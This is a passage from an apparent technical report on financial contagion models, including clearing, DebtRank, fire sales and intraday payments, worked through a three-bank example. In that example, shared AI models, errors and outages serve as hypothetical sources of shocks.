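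This is a strong reason to doubt that defaults alone often cause long cascades, but it holds only for clearing without default costs. Young and Glasserman stress that bankruptcy costs, falling valuations and loss of confidence can amplify shocks. With a recovery rate of 75 per cent, all three banks fail as soon as A loses more than 20, well below the bound of 32.5. The assumption about the odds of further losses is also questionable for AI, because an error that has already damaged many loans may well have damaged many more.

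### The worst shock of a given size

Nobody has a long record of AI failures from which to estimate such odds. Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks*, avoid this problem by not using probabilities. They fix a limit on how far asset prices can move, search for the most damaging movement within it, and repeat the search with larger limits. The result is a curve showing the worst-case loss at each limit, measured as unpaid debts between banks.

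The curve stays at zero until the shock exceeds the smallest ratio of equity to exposure among the banks. The valuation error at the AI provider P affects long-term assets of 60 at A and 50 at B. Each bank has equity of 10, so the ratios are 10/60 and 10/50, and an error of up to 16.7 per cent can't make any bank default.

Beyond this threshold the curve rises, and at first each additional unit of shock does at least as much damage as the one before. The most dangerous kind of shock can also change as shocks get larger. In one simulated network, a fall in one asset's price did the most damage when shocks were moderate, and it made a single bank default. When shocks were larger, a fall in a different asset's price did the most damage, and three other banks defaulted instead. A supervisor who protected only the first bank would have been unprepared for the larger shocks.

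At a higher threshold, some bank can no longer pay even its creditors outside the network, who are paid first in this version of the model. From there on, the curve can jump. Calafiore and colleagues give an example in which two banks owe each other 1, and each has 0.6 to spare after paying outsiders. If a shock of 1.2 hits the first bank, it can pay only 0.4, and the second, with 0.6 of its own, can just pay its full debt of 1. If the shock is any larger, the second bank pays slightly less, so the first has less to pay with. This repeats until the first pays nothing and the second pays 0.6, so unpaid debt jumps from 0.6 to 1.4.

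The leap overstates the harm, because both banks' shareholders had already lost everything and outside creditors lose only the tiny addition to the shock. The payments circulating between the banks are what collapse. With default costs, real losses can jump too. At a recovery rate of 75 per cent, if A loses exactly 20, only A fails and total losses are 40. If A loses slightly more, all three banks fail and total losses are about 85.

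Beyond the higher threshold, the worst case is hard to find because the computer has to consider which banks stop paying altogether. Calafiore and colleagues get a lower bound on the worst-case shortfall from the shocks they try, and an upper bound from a separate calculation. In a simulated network of 25 banks and five assets, with shocks up to twice the threshold, the worst of 1,536 trial shocks left 10.5 per cent of interbank debt unpaid, while the first upper bound was 16.8 per cent. Dividing the range of shocks into smaller regions and calculating a bound for each lowered the overall upper bound to 10.5 per cent, which proved that they had found the worst case. This extra step took less than half a second. The method finds the worst price movement but doesn't account for changes in banks' behaviour, since it assumes that every bank still pays by the same rule.

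### What the equation assumes about conduct

The clearing equation includes a behavioural rule that each participant pays everything it owes or, if it can't, everything it has. Each part of the equation also fixes something that participants might change in a crisis.

The model fixes the debts p̄, so nobody renegotiates. In the case of the faulty credit model, A's creditors would do better to accept 80 per cent of their claims and spare A a formal default. A would then pay 72 instead of about 50, and B and C would survive. The model also fixes the external assets e once the shock has struck, so nobody withdraws deposits or pushes down prices by selling. A's depositors wait and lose 10, although the first to withdraw could have recovered their money in full. Finally, the equation treats every asset as money. Of the 72 that A pays without default costs, 20 is its own cash and 20 comes from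 C. The other 32 comes from loans, which A would have to sell at exactly their recorded value.

The minimum in the formula means that no bank holds back money it could pay, whether out of caution or because refusing would be profitable, as in models of strategic non-payment. All payments happen at once, so no bank delays to see what others do. Models of clearing over several dates relax this assumption. Ghrist and colleagues list the static network and the absence of strategic behaviour among the main weaknesses of the original model. If an AI agent managed B's cash and stopped payments in response to news of A's losses, B would still pay its 90 in the model.

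Researchers have also put clearing inside models with more active banks. In *Held-to-Maturity Accounting*, Li and Yang (2026) study an accounting rule that lets banks postpone reporting losses on bonds. They simulate banks that choose whom to lend to, learn from experience and adjust their borrowing, and they settle the banks' debts with clearing rules based on Eisenberg and Noe's and on Rogers and Veraart's. When the banks took a given loss all at once, about 12 of them defaulted on average. When the same loss arrived in two parts, the average fell to 1.7, and in three parts to 0.08. Li and Yang attribute the difference largely to the time banks had to reduce their leverage between losses, which a single clearing calculation does not allow for.

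## Counting losses before anyone defaults: DebtRank

Suppose A loses only 2 of its equity of 10, perhaps because an AI model approved a few bad loans. A can still pay everyone in full, so the clearing model passes no losses on to B or C. But B has lent 30 to A, which can now absorb only 8 more in losses. A buyer would probably offer less for that loan, so if B values its loans at what they would sell for, B has lost money too, and DebtRank counts that loss.

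### Why a weaker borrower's debt is worth less

The value of a loan depends on how likely the borrower is to default and how much the lender would then recover. Suppose A's loss raises its chance of default from 1 to 3 per cent, and creditors of a failed bank recover half of their money. B's expected loss on its claim of 30 then rises by 1 per cent of the claim, or 0.3. Writing down the claim by that amount reduces B's equity, which gives C a reason to write down its own claim on B.

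The economist Robert Merton gave this reasoning a mathematical form in 1974. Banks apply it to derivatives contracts, where they call the write-down a credit valuation adjustment. According to the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, roughly two thirds of the losses attributed to counterparties' credit risk in the financial crisis came from such adjustments and about a third from defaults (quoted in Barucca, Bardoscia and colleagues, 2016, *Network Valuation in Financial Systems*). The figure doesn't apply to every loan, because accounting rules often let a bank keep a loan on its books at close to its original value until repayment looks doubtful.

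### The original algorithm

Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, wanted to measure how much of a network's economic value one institution's distress could affect. They give each bank a number *h*, the share of its equity that it has lost, and a state: undistressed, distressed or inactive. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Give the banks that suffer the shock their starting value of *h* and mark them as distressed.
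2. Each distressed bank passes its *h* on to its lenders. For each lender, multiply *h* by the lender's claim divided by the lender's equity, or by 1 if the claim is larger than the equity.
3. Each lender adds what it receives to its own *h*, up to a maximum of 1. An undistressed lender becomes distressed.
4. The banks that have just transmitted become inactive. They can still lose equity, but they never transmit again.
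5. Repeat from step 2 until no distressed banks remain.

A bank's DebtRank is the average *h* at the end, weighted by each bank's share of all interbank lending, minus the distress at the start.

The limit of one transmission prevents repeated counting when debts form a loop. If A's distress reaches C and then returns to A, an algorithm without the limit would send it around again and count the same loss repeatedly. Deleting the loops from the network would also prevent this, but it would remove real debts and understate the damage.

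In the example, A starts with an *h* of 0.2. B's and C's claims on A are at least as large as their equity, so both receive the full 0.2. In the next round B passes 0.2 to C, and C passes 0.2 to A. A and C have then lost 4 each and B has lost 2, for a total of 10. None of the three has failed. C never passes on the loss that reached it through B, because it had already transmitted a loss.

Battiston and colleagues applied the method to the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes during the financial crisis. The default of one institution affected 8 per cent of the network's value on average early in the crisis, and 52 per cent near the peak. The actual debts between these institutions were confidential, so the researchers used shareholdings as a stand-in and increased the impacts as stock market values fell. Some of the rise therefore follows directly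 from falling share prices, and the researchers urge caution about the findings.

### The version derived from balance sheets

In a second paper named *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) derived a similar rule from accounting. They keep external assets fixed after the initial shock and all debts at face value, so a bank's equity can change only when its claims on other banks change in value. They must also assume that lenders write down their claims by the same percentage as the borrower's equity has fallen. If A loses 20 per cent of its equity, B writes 20 per cent off its loan of 30 to A. B therefore loses 6, or 60 per cent of its own equity.

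B's percentage loss is three times A's because B's claim on A is three times B's equity. This ratio is the interbank leverage, and the leverage matrix Λ lists it for every pair of banks.

| Lender | Claim on A ÷ equity | Claim on B ÷ equity | Claim on C ÷ equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The rule for updating losses is

h(t+1) = min(1, h(t) + Λ[h(t) − h(t−1)]).

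Here h(t) lists the share of initial equity each bank has lost by round t. The square brackets contain the new losses in that round, and the minimum caps each bank's loss at its initial equity. After a bank has failed and its lenders have written off their claims on it, its column in Λ becomes zero.

In Bardoscia and colleagues' version, banks pass on only their new losses, so a loss can go round a loop many times without being counted twice. The original 2012 algorithm passes on a bank's whole loss to date, so it would count losses twice if banks could transmit repeatedly. Bardoscia and colleagues prove that the original never gives larger losses than their version. The two give the same losses if only one path leads from the shocked bank to each of the others and no claim exceeds the lender's equity.

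Under the new rule, a loss of 2 at A ruins everyone. B loses 6 and C loses 2 on their claims on A. In the next round, B's loss would cost C another 18, which is more than C has left, so C is ruined. C's earlier loss costs A 4 in the same round. A then writes off the rest of its claim on C, which ruins A, and A's loss of 4 costs B 12, which ruins B.

This result assumes that lenders expect to recover nothing from a borrower that defaults. If they expected to recover 80 per cent, they would write down their claims by only a fifth as much. A's loss of 20 per cent of its equity would then reduce B's claim by 4 per cent, or 1.2.

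| Round | A loses | B loses | C loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the shock) | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| All later rounds | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| **Total** | **2.58** | **1.55** | **1.44** |

The losses total about 5.6. With the same write-downs but only one transmission per bank, the process would stop after round 3 with a total of about 4.5.

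Clearing without default costs never adds to a loss, but in this example DebtRank turns a loss of 2 into 5.6. The extra 3.6 appears because lenders write down their claims while borrowers still carry the full debt. B values its loan to A at about 28.5, although A still owes 30. If A eventually repays everything, B recovers the difference. DebtRank also counts only lost equity, so its total can't exceed the three banks' combined equity of 30, whereas a clearing calculation includes depositors' losses.

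Both versions are still in use. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (2026) applies the original to detailed data on euro-area banks. It runs the algorithm twice, with equity as the buffer against credit losses and liquid assets as the buffer against withdrawn funding. *The systemic impact of edges in financial networks* (2025) uses the balance-sheet version under the name "differential DebtRank". Readers need to know which version produced a DebtRank result, because in the three-bank example no bank fails under one version and all three fail under the other.

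### Testing whether shocks die out

Whether losses fade or grow depends on the largest eigenvalue of Λ. This number, λ, is the factor by which losses grow from one round to the next, averaged over many rounds. For the three banks it solves

λ³ = 2λ + 18.

The 2 is the product of the leverage ratios round the short loop between A and C (1 × 2), and the 18 is the product round the loop through all three banks (3 × 3 × 2). The solution is about 2.9. With write-downs at 20 per cent of the full rate, every entry in the matrix shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the eigenvalue falls to about 0.57.

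If the largest eigenvalue is below one, each loss eventually fades. If no bank fails, the final losses are (I − Λ)⁻¹h(1), where I is the identity matrix and h(1) is the initial shock. Caravelli (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, notes that economists use the same formula to calculate the total production an economy needs to meet a given demand.

If the eigenvalue is above one, any shock, however small, grows until at least one bank fails. The failed bank then drops out of the matrix, which can bring the eigenvalue below one and stop the shock from growing while other banks are still solvent. Bardoscia and colleagues suggest that regulators track the eigenvalue over time, which they could do without guessing where the next shock will come from.

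The test is sensitive to the write-down rate. In the example, the eigenvalue passes one when the rate reaches about 35 per cent of the full write-down. A's loss of 2 costs the three banks a total of 5.6 at a rate of 20 per cent and 18 at 30 per cent.

A network can also be dangerous when its largest eigenvalue is below one. Suppose C owed its 20 to depositors instead of to A, and A held 20 in government bonds. The network would have no loops, and its largest eigenvalue would be zero. But with full write-downs, a loss of 2 at A would still cost B 6 and wipe out C, because C's claim on B is three times its equity. An eigenvalue below one means that losses eventually stop circulating, but an analyst has to calculate separately how much damage they do before then.

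### European banks, 2008–2013

Bardoscia and colleagues applied their version to 183 publicly listed European banks, using balance sheets from 2008 to 2013. The data gave only each bank's interbank totals, so for every year they sampled 100 networks that matched those totals, each with 5 per cent of all possible links. They then cut the value of every bank's external assets by 0.5 per cent and let the losses spread until they stopped.

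The final loss of equity was about three times the direct loss in normal periods and six times during the crisis. Even the direct loss can be large, because banks have little equity compared with their assets. A bank whose external assets are 30 times its equity loses 15 per cent of its equity when those assets fall by 0.5 per cent. If the network multiplied that loss by six, the bank would lose 90 per cent of its equity. In 2008 a shock of 0.5 per cent was enough to push losses close to their ceiling, while in 2013 it took a shock about five times as large. For shocks beyond that point, the amplification factor gets smaller because little equity is left to lose.

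The researchers also shocked one bank at a time. The banks that did the most damage to others tended to suffer the most from shocks elsewhere, so risk was concentrated in a few institutions.

The original 2012 algorithm gives smaller losses for the same banks, by a factor of 1.3 in 2008 and 1.7 in 2013. In *Leveraging the network*, Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues (2015) show that when a shock hits every bank at once, every bank is distressed from the start, passes on its distress once and becomes inactive, so the process ends after one round. The original algorithm is therefore a poor choice for common exposures, such as an error in a valuation model that many banks use.

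The estimated European losses may be too high, because the calculation assumes that lenders recover nothing from a failed bank, even though the data include repurchase agreements, which are in effect loans backed by collateral. *Leveraging the network* acknowledges that including them leads to large contagion effects. The fall in risk between 2008 and 2013 is more believable than the level in any one year, because the calculation uses the same assumptions for every year.

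### The non-linear version

Under the 2015 rule, a bank that loses 1 per cent of its equity in an ordinary week causes its lenders to write 1 per cent off their claims. Models that spread losses only after a default have the opposite fault, because they ignore a borrower that has lost 99 per cent. Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Distress propagation in complex networks*, argue that reality probably lies somewhere in between, and propose a rule with one adjustable parameter, α:

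p = h × e^(α(h − 1)).

Here *p* is the probability of default that lenders assign to a borrower that has lost a share *h* of its equity. Lenders reduce the value of their claims by the proportion *p*, again assuming no recovery. When α is zero, *p* equals *h* and the rule is the linear one. As α grows, lenders ignore moderate losses and react sharply to severe ones, and at the extreme they react only to default. The researchers interpret 1/α as a soft threshold, the share of equity a bank typically has to lose before its lenders react much.

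The outcome of A's loss of 2 depends almost entirely on the rule.

| Rule | B's first loss on its claim on A | Total equity lost | Banks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | 0 | 2.0 | none |
| Non-linear, α = 5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | none |
| Linear, 20% write-down | 1.2 | 5.6 | none |
| Non-linear, α = 2 | 1.2 | 6.0 | none |
| Original (2012) | 2.0 | 10.0 | none |
| Linear, full write-down | 6.0 | 30.0 | all three |

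The linear rule with a 20 per cent write-down and the non-linear rule with α = 2 give similar results here, but the results would differ sharply if the shock were slightly larger. Under the non-linear rule, a loss of 2.2 at A would make all three banks fail, because each round pushes the banks into the range where lenders react more strongly. Under the linear rule, total losses would rise only from 5.6 to 6.1. The stability test does not predict these failures. Under the non-linear rule, small shocks die out if α is greater than the natural logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which is about 1.06 here, so α = 2 passes the test.

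With the same 183 European banks, a low α led to the loss of almost all equity in 2008, and a high α with a small shock led to almost no loss. The banks were more robust in 2013 than in 2008 whatever the value of α. *Distress propagation in complex networks* does not estimate α and leaves that to regulators and practitioners, who could in principle set a different value for each bank.

The shape of the rule also matters when several institutions get into trouble together. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) reports DebtRank simulations of the simultaneous failure of every possible pair of banks in a reconstructed network of 19. The losses from a joint failure never exceeded the sum of the losses from the two separate failures. DebtRank can only cap losses, so it cannot make a joint failure worse than that sum. Using it to study a correlated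 AI failure would therefore rule out that possibility from the start, whereas a rule that steepens as losses grow would allow for it.

### Does linear transmission overstate small shocks?

In *The role of debt valuation factors in systemic risk assessment*, Fortuna and Szwabiński (2024) think that linear DebtRank overstates losses on bank debt. They used data on 15 large American banks and five fund companies and reduced the value of external assets by 7 per cent. Under linear DebtRank, the debt of the four largest banks was then worth about 20 per cent of face value, which they call implausibly low. A bank on the brink of default still has assets roughly equal to its debts, so its creditors should get most of their money back, and the state insures many deposits. When they gave recovery the same weight as the risk of default, the debt was worth about 60 per cent of face value. They chose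 equal weights as a convenient starting point, not as an estimate, so the 60 per cent figure is no more reliable than the 20 per cent figure.

Barucca and colleagues give the best defence of the linear rule. They show that it holds exactly if the borrower's further losses are equally likely to be any amount between zero and its initial equity, and if lenders recover nothing after a default. For instance, A started with equity of 10 and has 8 left after losing 2. If its further losses are equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10, it has a one in five chance of losing more than 8 and defaulting. Lenders would then recover nothing, so a claim on A is worth 20 per cent less.

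This shows that the rule is consistent, but also how much depends on the recovery assumption. If A lost another 10, the most this reasoning allows, it would be short by only 2 on debts of 90. If A's creditors shared that shortfall as they do in the clearing model, without default costs, B's expected loss on its claim would be less than 0.1. Assuming no recovery raises it to 6. *Leveraging the network* defends assuming no recovery as realistic in the short run, and creditors of a failed bank do often wait a long time for their money, but their claims usually have some market value in the meantime. *Leveraging the network* also concedes that the true relationship is probably S-shaped, with little effect from small losses, and treats the straight line as an approximation to the middle of the curve.

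On balance, the objection is right for small shocks in calm markets. It is weaker in a panic, because lenders who can't tell which banks are sound may mark down debts by far more than expected losses justify. So the linear rule with full write-downs is better treated as a severe scenario than as a forecast. Fortuna and Szwabiński themselves found more failures when they let debt lose value faster as a bank weakened, so a more detailed model does not always predict fewer failures. An analyst can reasonably use DebtRank to compare years or rank banks, and should report the losses it estimates under a range of write-down rules.

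Each of these write-down rules is a response rule, a fixed assumption about how a market would react. In the model, lenders reprice their claims on a weakened bank but never demand collateral, refuse to renew a loan or sell other assets. They also react to a given loss the same way on a quiet day as during a run.

A shared AI model could change the rule banks use to write down their claims. Suppose A and B both valued their claims on other banks with a model from provider P, and an update led them to write down claims at 40 per cent of the full rate while C stayed at 20. The same loss of 2 at A would then cost the three banks 23.6 instead of 5.6, although every debt and balance sheet was the same as before.

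## How large the cascades come out on real data

In the three-bank example, B's loan to A is three times B's equity, so losses spread easily. Large banks rarely lend that much to one borrower. In early 1998, the median overnight loan from an American bank with more than $1 billion of capital was about 1 per cent of the bank's capital, although for the smallest banks it was more than twice their capital. Simulations on real debts therefore give a better idea than the example of how far defaults would spread.

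### Simulations on actual debts

Furfine (1999), in *Interbank Exposures*, used two months of records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, to work out which banks had lent to which. If one bank sent another $10 million and got back $10,001,527.78 the next day, the first payment was almost certainly an overnight loan at 5.5 per cent. He found such loans among 719 banks, which held over 70 per cent of American commercial banking assets. He then assumed that the largest borrower failed and calculated which lenders would lose more than their capital.

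When lenders lost 40 per cent of their claims, a typical figure for American bank failures in the 1980s, between two and six other banks failed, depending on the day. Together they held at most 0.8 per cent of the industry's assets, and their failures almost never brought down other banks. When lenders lost 5 per cent, no other bank failed. Even when lenders lost everything, at most 21 banks failed, with just under 3.5 per cent of assets. But overnight loans made up only about 14 per cent of the exposures between banks that Furfine could measure, and he presents his results as a lower bound.

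Most later studies used the same procedure. One bank fails by assumption, its lenders lose a fixed share of their claims, and any lender whose total losses exceed its capital fails in the next round. The outcome can depend heavily on the loss rate. If A fails and the loss rate is 30 per cent, B loses 9 and C loses 3, and both survive. At 40 per cent, B loses 12 and fails. C then has claims totalling 40 on two failed banks, so it loses 16 and fails too.

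Upper (2007) compared such studies across countries in *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, an earlier version of his survey. In the worst simulated cases, a single failure brought down banks with 16 per cent of total assets in Italy and in Britain, and 20 per cent in Belgium. Studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little contagion.

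A study of Germany and another of the Netherlands produced far worse results, with about three quarters of the banking system failing. Upper gives both scenarios a probability of zero. The "bank" that failed in the Dutch scenario stood for all the banks in the rest of Europe, and no domestic failure affected more than 7 per cent of Dutch assets. The German scenario left out guarantees from the state and from other banks, and including them reduced the damage to 15 per cent. An analyst who gets a result this large should first check whether the initial failure could happen.

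A high loss rate can be a reasonable assumption because recovery can be very slow. Herstatt's creditors had recovered 72 per cent of their money by 1999, 25 years after the bank failed. A lender that needs cash this week may have to treat nearly all of its claim as lost.

These studies mostly start with one bank failing for reasons of its own, an unusual event. *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (Elsinger, Lehar and Summer, 2002) instead simulates changes in interest rates, exchange rates, share prices and the business cycle, which hit many Austrian banks at once. It distinguishes banks that fail because of their own losses from those that fail only because other banks don't pay them. The 2006 version concludes that similarity between banks' portfolios is a greater source of risk than contagion. Contagion was rare, but it could still wipe out a major part of the system. Upper reports a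 worst case in which contagion brought down banks with 37 per cent of all assets.

Supervisors have collected much better data since 2008, and estimated losses have fallen. *Macroprudential Stress-Test Models* (Aikman, Beale and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of seven large British banks in which contagion through debts cost between £20 billion and £140 billion on 2008 data, and roughly nothing on 2016 data. By 2016, banks had more capital and had lent each other less. The £140 billion figure assumes that creditors of a failed bank recover nothing. If they recovered 80 per cent, the loss would be less than a fifth as large.

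The links between banks still matter. In *Cross border interbank contagion in the european banking sector*, Gabrieli et al. estimated loans between European banks from payment records and found that the structure of the network had a critical effect on how losses spread. A bank's position in the network helped explain whether it defaulted, although its own financial ratios explained more.

### How much the loss rule matters

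The simulations of single failures agree partly because in all of them losses spread only after a default. *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico, 2016) tests how much this matters by applying five loss rules to the same 50 large European banks in every quarter from the end of 2005 to September 2015, using 1,000 possible networks generated for each quarter. The rules are clearing, clearing with default costs, the fixed loss rate, and the 2012 and 2015 versions of DebtRank.

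After a 1 per cent fall in the value of external assets, the clearing model added almost nothing to the direct losses, even during the financial crisis. Clearing with default costs added visible losses only in the worst periods, such as early 2009. Both versions of DebtRank added more throughout, and the losses they produced rose in the years before the crisis.

Clearing gives such low figures because it only shares out the initial loss. When A loses 28, the other two banks bear 8 of this between them. If A had owed its whole interbank debt of 40 to B, B would have lost all 8 and C nothing. If banks had no outside creditors, their combined loss of equity would equal the initial shock under any pattern of debts. Visentin and colleagues therefore compare a banking system under clearing to a single large bank.

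Some critics find it worrying that practitioners used clearing models to conclude that contagion was unlikely. This criticism is only partly fair, because Upper found that few studies calculated loss rates with these models and that most assumed a fixed rate, which can add to losses.

The same loss of 28 at A shows how far the rules can diverge.

| Loss rule | Equity lost by the three banks | Banks that fail |
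|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss rate of 5% | 12.0 | A |
| Clearing | 18.0 | A |
| DebtRank (2015), 20% write-down | 21.6 | A |
| Fixed loss rate of 40% | 30.0 | all three |
| Clearing, 75% recovery | 30.0 | all three |
| DebtRank (2015), full write-down | 30.0 | all three |

The result in the top row is impossible if all creditors rank equally. A is 18 short on debts of 90, so its creditors must lose at least 20 per cent. Anyone who uses a fixed loss rate should check it against the failed bank's balance sheet in this way.

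Visentin and colleagues prove that clearing never gives larger losses than clearing with default costs, which in turn never gives larger losses than the 2015 version of DebtRank. This ranking does not hold for every recovery rate. In the table, clearing with default costs destroys more equity than DebtRank with a mild write-down, because creditors recover much less under clearing with default costs. Two rules are comparable only if their recovery assumptions are similar.

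The size of the shock also matters. In one of the networks for 2010, almost no banks, if any, failed when external assets lost less than 1.5 per cent, so only DebtRank produced further losses. Above 3 per cent, most banks failed from the shock itself, and all the rules produced roughly similar results. Between these levels, the results of the three rules other than DebtRank depended on whether certain well-connected banks failed, so an analyst would need exact data on the debts between banks.

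### Fire sales with a fixed selling rule

Caccioli concludes that shared holdings generally cause more contagion than loans between banks. The usual mechanism is a fire sale, a hurried sale that pushes down prices.

In the simplest models, each bank has a target for its overall leverage. When a loss pushes leverage above the target, the bank sells assets and repays debt until it is back on target. If its leverage was λ before it lost an amount ℓ, it has to sell

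(λ − 1) × ℓ.

A bank with several kinds of asset sells some of each, in proportion to its holdings. The price of each asset then falls by a fraction αx, where x is the share of the asset that banks have sold and α measures how sensitive the price is to sales.

Suppose the three banks' "other external assets" are all the same bond, of which they hold 160 in total, and the banks sell only bonds. A loses 2 in cash to a fraud that its AI screening missed. Its leverage rises from 10 to 98/8, or 12.25. To return to 10, it has to sell 9 × 2 = 18 of bonds, which is 11.25 per cent of the total. If α is 0.1, the price falls by about 1.1 per cent. A loses another 0.5 on its remaining bonds, and B and C lose about 0.6 each, although neither was involved in the fraud. All three are now above their leverage targets and have to sell.

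| When banks sell | Price fall if banks sell 10% of the bonds | Further losses after one round | Further losses in the end | Bonds sold in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever leverage exceeds its starting level | 1% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 40% |
| Whenever leverage exceeds its starting level | 2% | 3.2 | 12.5 | 90% |
| Only when leverage exceeds 12.5 | 1% or 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only after insolvency | 1% or 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

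A loss of 2 is less than 1 per cent of the banks' combined assets, so it is hard to believe that it would lead them to sell 40 per cent of their bonds, let alone 90 per cent. Real banks usually keep spare capital so that they don't have to react to every small loss. The volume of sales is worth checking in any fire-sale model, because an implausible selling rule often shows up there first.

Estimates for real banks vary just as widely. Aikman and colleagues compare two models of European banks. In a 2015 model by Greenwood and colleagues, 90 banks return to a fixed leverage target after writing off half of their Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government bonds. The write-off costs 40 per cent of their core equity, and the fire sales cost another 245 per cent, far more than they had left. To return to its target, a bank that loses 40 per cent of its equity has to sell assets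 worth 40 per cent of its debts. In a 2017 model by Cont and Schaanning, banks sell assets only after their leverage crosses a threshold, and fire sales cost between 0 and 50 per cent of core equity.

The selling rule explains only part of the difference. Greenwood and colleagues let banks sell every kind of asset, and assume that a sale of 10 billion lowers any price by 0.1 per cent. Cont and Schaanning let banks sell only securities and similar holdings, and assume that the same sale lowers prices by 0.02 to 13.6 per cent, depending on the asset. But with shocks of the same size, the average bank in their model lost about a third as much as in Greenwood and colleagues' model.

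*Financial instability transition under heterogeneous investments and portfolio diversification* (Forer, Budnick and colleagues, 2025) models banks that buy and sell assets to stay at a leverage target. Amplification rises with λ − 1 and with the overlap between portfolios, and falls when assets are easier to sell. The system is most stable when diversification is moderate. If banks diversify too little, each asset has few investors and its price moves sharply when one of them trades. Too much diversification leaves banks owning the same assets, so losses spread more easily.

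Caccioli describes a study of Austrian banks in which neither debts nor shared holdings caused large cascades alone, but the two together did if the banks' external assets were similar enough. In a euro-area model that Aikman and colleagues describe, losses on loans exceeded losses from fire sales and withdrawn funding, but far more banks defaulted because they ran out of cash than because they were insolvent.

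### A test against actual bank failures

Researchers have rarely checked whether contagion models pick out the banks that actually fail. Ramadiah, Fricke and Caccioli (2020) did so for the United States in *Backtesting macroprudential stress tests*. They used the balance sheets of 7,783 commercial banks at the end of 2007, divided into 14 asset classes, and a list of bank failures from 2008 to mid-2011. The list included 306 of these banks, about 4 per cent.

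Each simulation cut the value of one asset class, let banks sell according to a fixed rule, lowered prices in response and recorded which banks became insolvent. The simulations covered many sizes of shock and price impact. The parameter γ set the selling rule. When γ is zero, banks always return to their original leverage. When it is infinite, they sell only after they default. In between, they sell little after small losses and much more after large ones. The score was the share of actual failures the model identified, minus the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would fail. Random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The score excludes banks that failed from the initial shock alone, so it measures only the contagion.

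Shocks to only two asset classes gave useful predictions. Shocks to loans for construction and land development scored up to 0.59, and shocks to loans on commercial property scored up to 0.42. These two classes made up about 16 per cent of the banks' assets. Shocks to home mortgages, which made up 24 per cent, predicted almost nothing, even though people often call the episode a mortgage crisis. Averaging over shocks to every class did little better than guessing, so a model of this kind is useful only if the analyst shocks the right asset.

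The best selling rule depended on the size of the shock and the price impact.

| Fall in value of the asset class | Best rule, moderate price impact | Best rule, strong price impact |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 30% | Return to original leverage | Return to original leverage |
| About 30–70% | Between the two extremes | Sell only after default |
| More than about 70% | Sell only after default | Sell only after default |

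With a weak price impact, the rule made little difference. After a small shock, only heavy selling spreads losses far enough to reach the banks that failed. After a large shock, the same amount of selling also brings down many banks that in reality survived. Running more rounds has a similar effect to heavier selling. In one case with a 30 per cent shock, when banks returned to their original leverage, every bank that really failed had also failed in the model by the second round. But so many survivors had failed in the model too that it was most accurate after one round. When banks sold only after default, the model took several rounds to become most accurate.

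The test cannot show how American banks actually behaved, because a rule with heavy selling can make up for a shock that is too small, and one with little selling for a shock that is too large. To identify the true rule, Ramadiah and colleagues would have needed separate evidence on the shock and the price impact, or records of what the banks sold.

It is also unclear how much the fire-sale mechanism adds. In most cases, the model predicted failures better than a simple regression that used only each bank's size and leverage. But a regression that also included the share of each asset class in a bank's portfolio beat the network model. Ramadiah and colleagues object that this regression is fitted to one crisis and couldn't predict the effects of a different shock. This is a good reason to prefer the network model for exploring new scenarios. But Ramadiah and colleagues also used the actual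 failures to choose which asset classes to focus on. The evidence for looking at what banks hold in common is stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how they sell.

### Choosing a rule in practice

Clearing is a loss rule that suits an orderly settlement in which everyone knows what the assets are worth and failure costs little. In other cases it gives a lower bound on losses. If a failure would lead to lawsuits or long delays, the analyst should add default costs, which Aikman and colleagues cite as an estimated $46 billion to $63 billion for Lehman Brothers. DebtRank is better suited to claims that lenders revalue at market prices, such as derivatives, than to ordinary loans. If the institutions own many of the same tradable assets, the model also needs a rule for how they sell them.

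These assumptions can matter more than the links. In the three-bank example, A's loss of 28 cannot bring down another bank under clearing, however A's debts are arranged, but a recovery rate of 75 per cent brings down both other banks. In the bond example, the links are the same in every row of the table, yet further losses range from 0 to 12.5. An analyst should therefore vary the recovery rate, the selling rule and the price impact before spending much effort on mapping the links more exactly. Better data on the links are most valuable for shocks of intermediate size, where the outcome depends on which banks fail.

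## Following payments through the day: dynamic and intraday clearing

The loss rules described so far work in rounds that have no length in hours or days. Real debts fall due at particular times, so a bank can run out of cash before its debtors pay. The order of payments can determine who is paid in full, and banks have a chance to react as time passes.

Suppose no loans have gone bad and the three banks' debts to one another all fall due today, at the times below. Each bank starts the day with 20 in cash, and no depositor withdraws anything.

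| Time | Payment due | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | B to C | 30 |
| 12:00 | C to A | 20 |
| 15:00 | A to B | 30 |
| 15:00 | A to C | 10 |

Under static clearing, no one defaults, because B receives 30 and pays 30, and A and C can also pay in full. But at 10:00 B has only 20 of the 30 it owes C, so it is short by 10 until A's payment arrives at 15:00. B is still solvent, with equity of 10. If A sent its payments through software from the AI provider P, and P went down at 14:00, B would stay short until the service came back.

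### Delay or failure

If a missed deadline counts only as a delay, the shortage does little harm. B pays C 20 at 10:00 and the other 10 at 15:00. C has 40 in the meantime, so it can pay A at noon, and by the end of the afternoon every bank has paid its debts.

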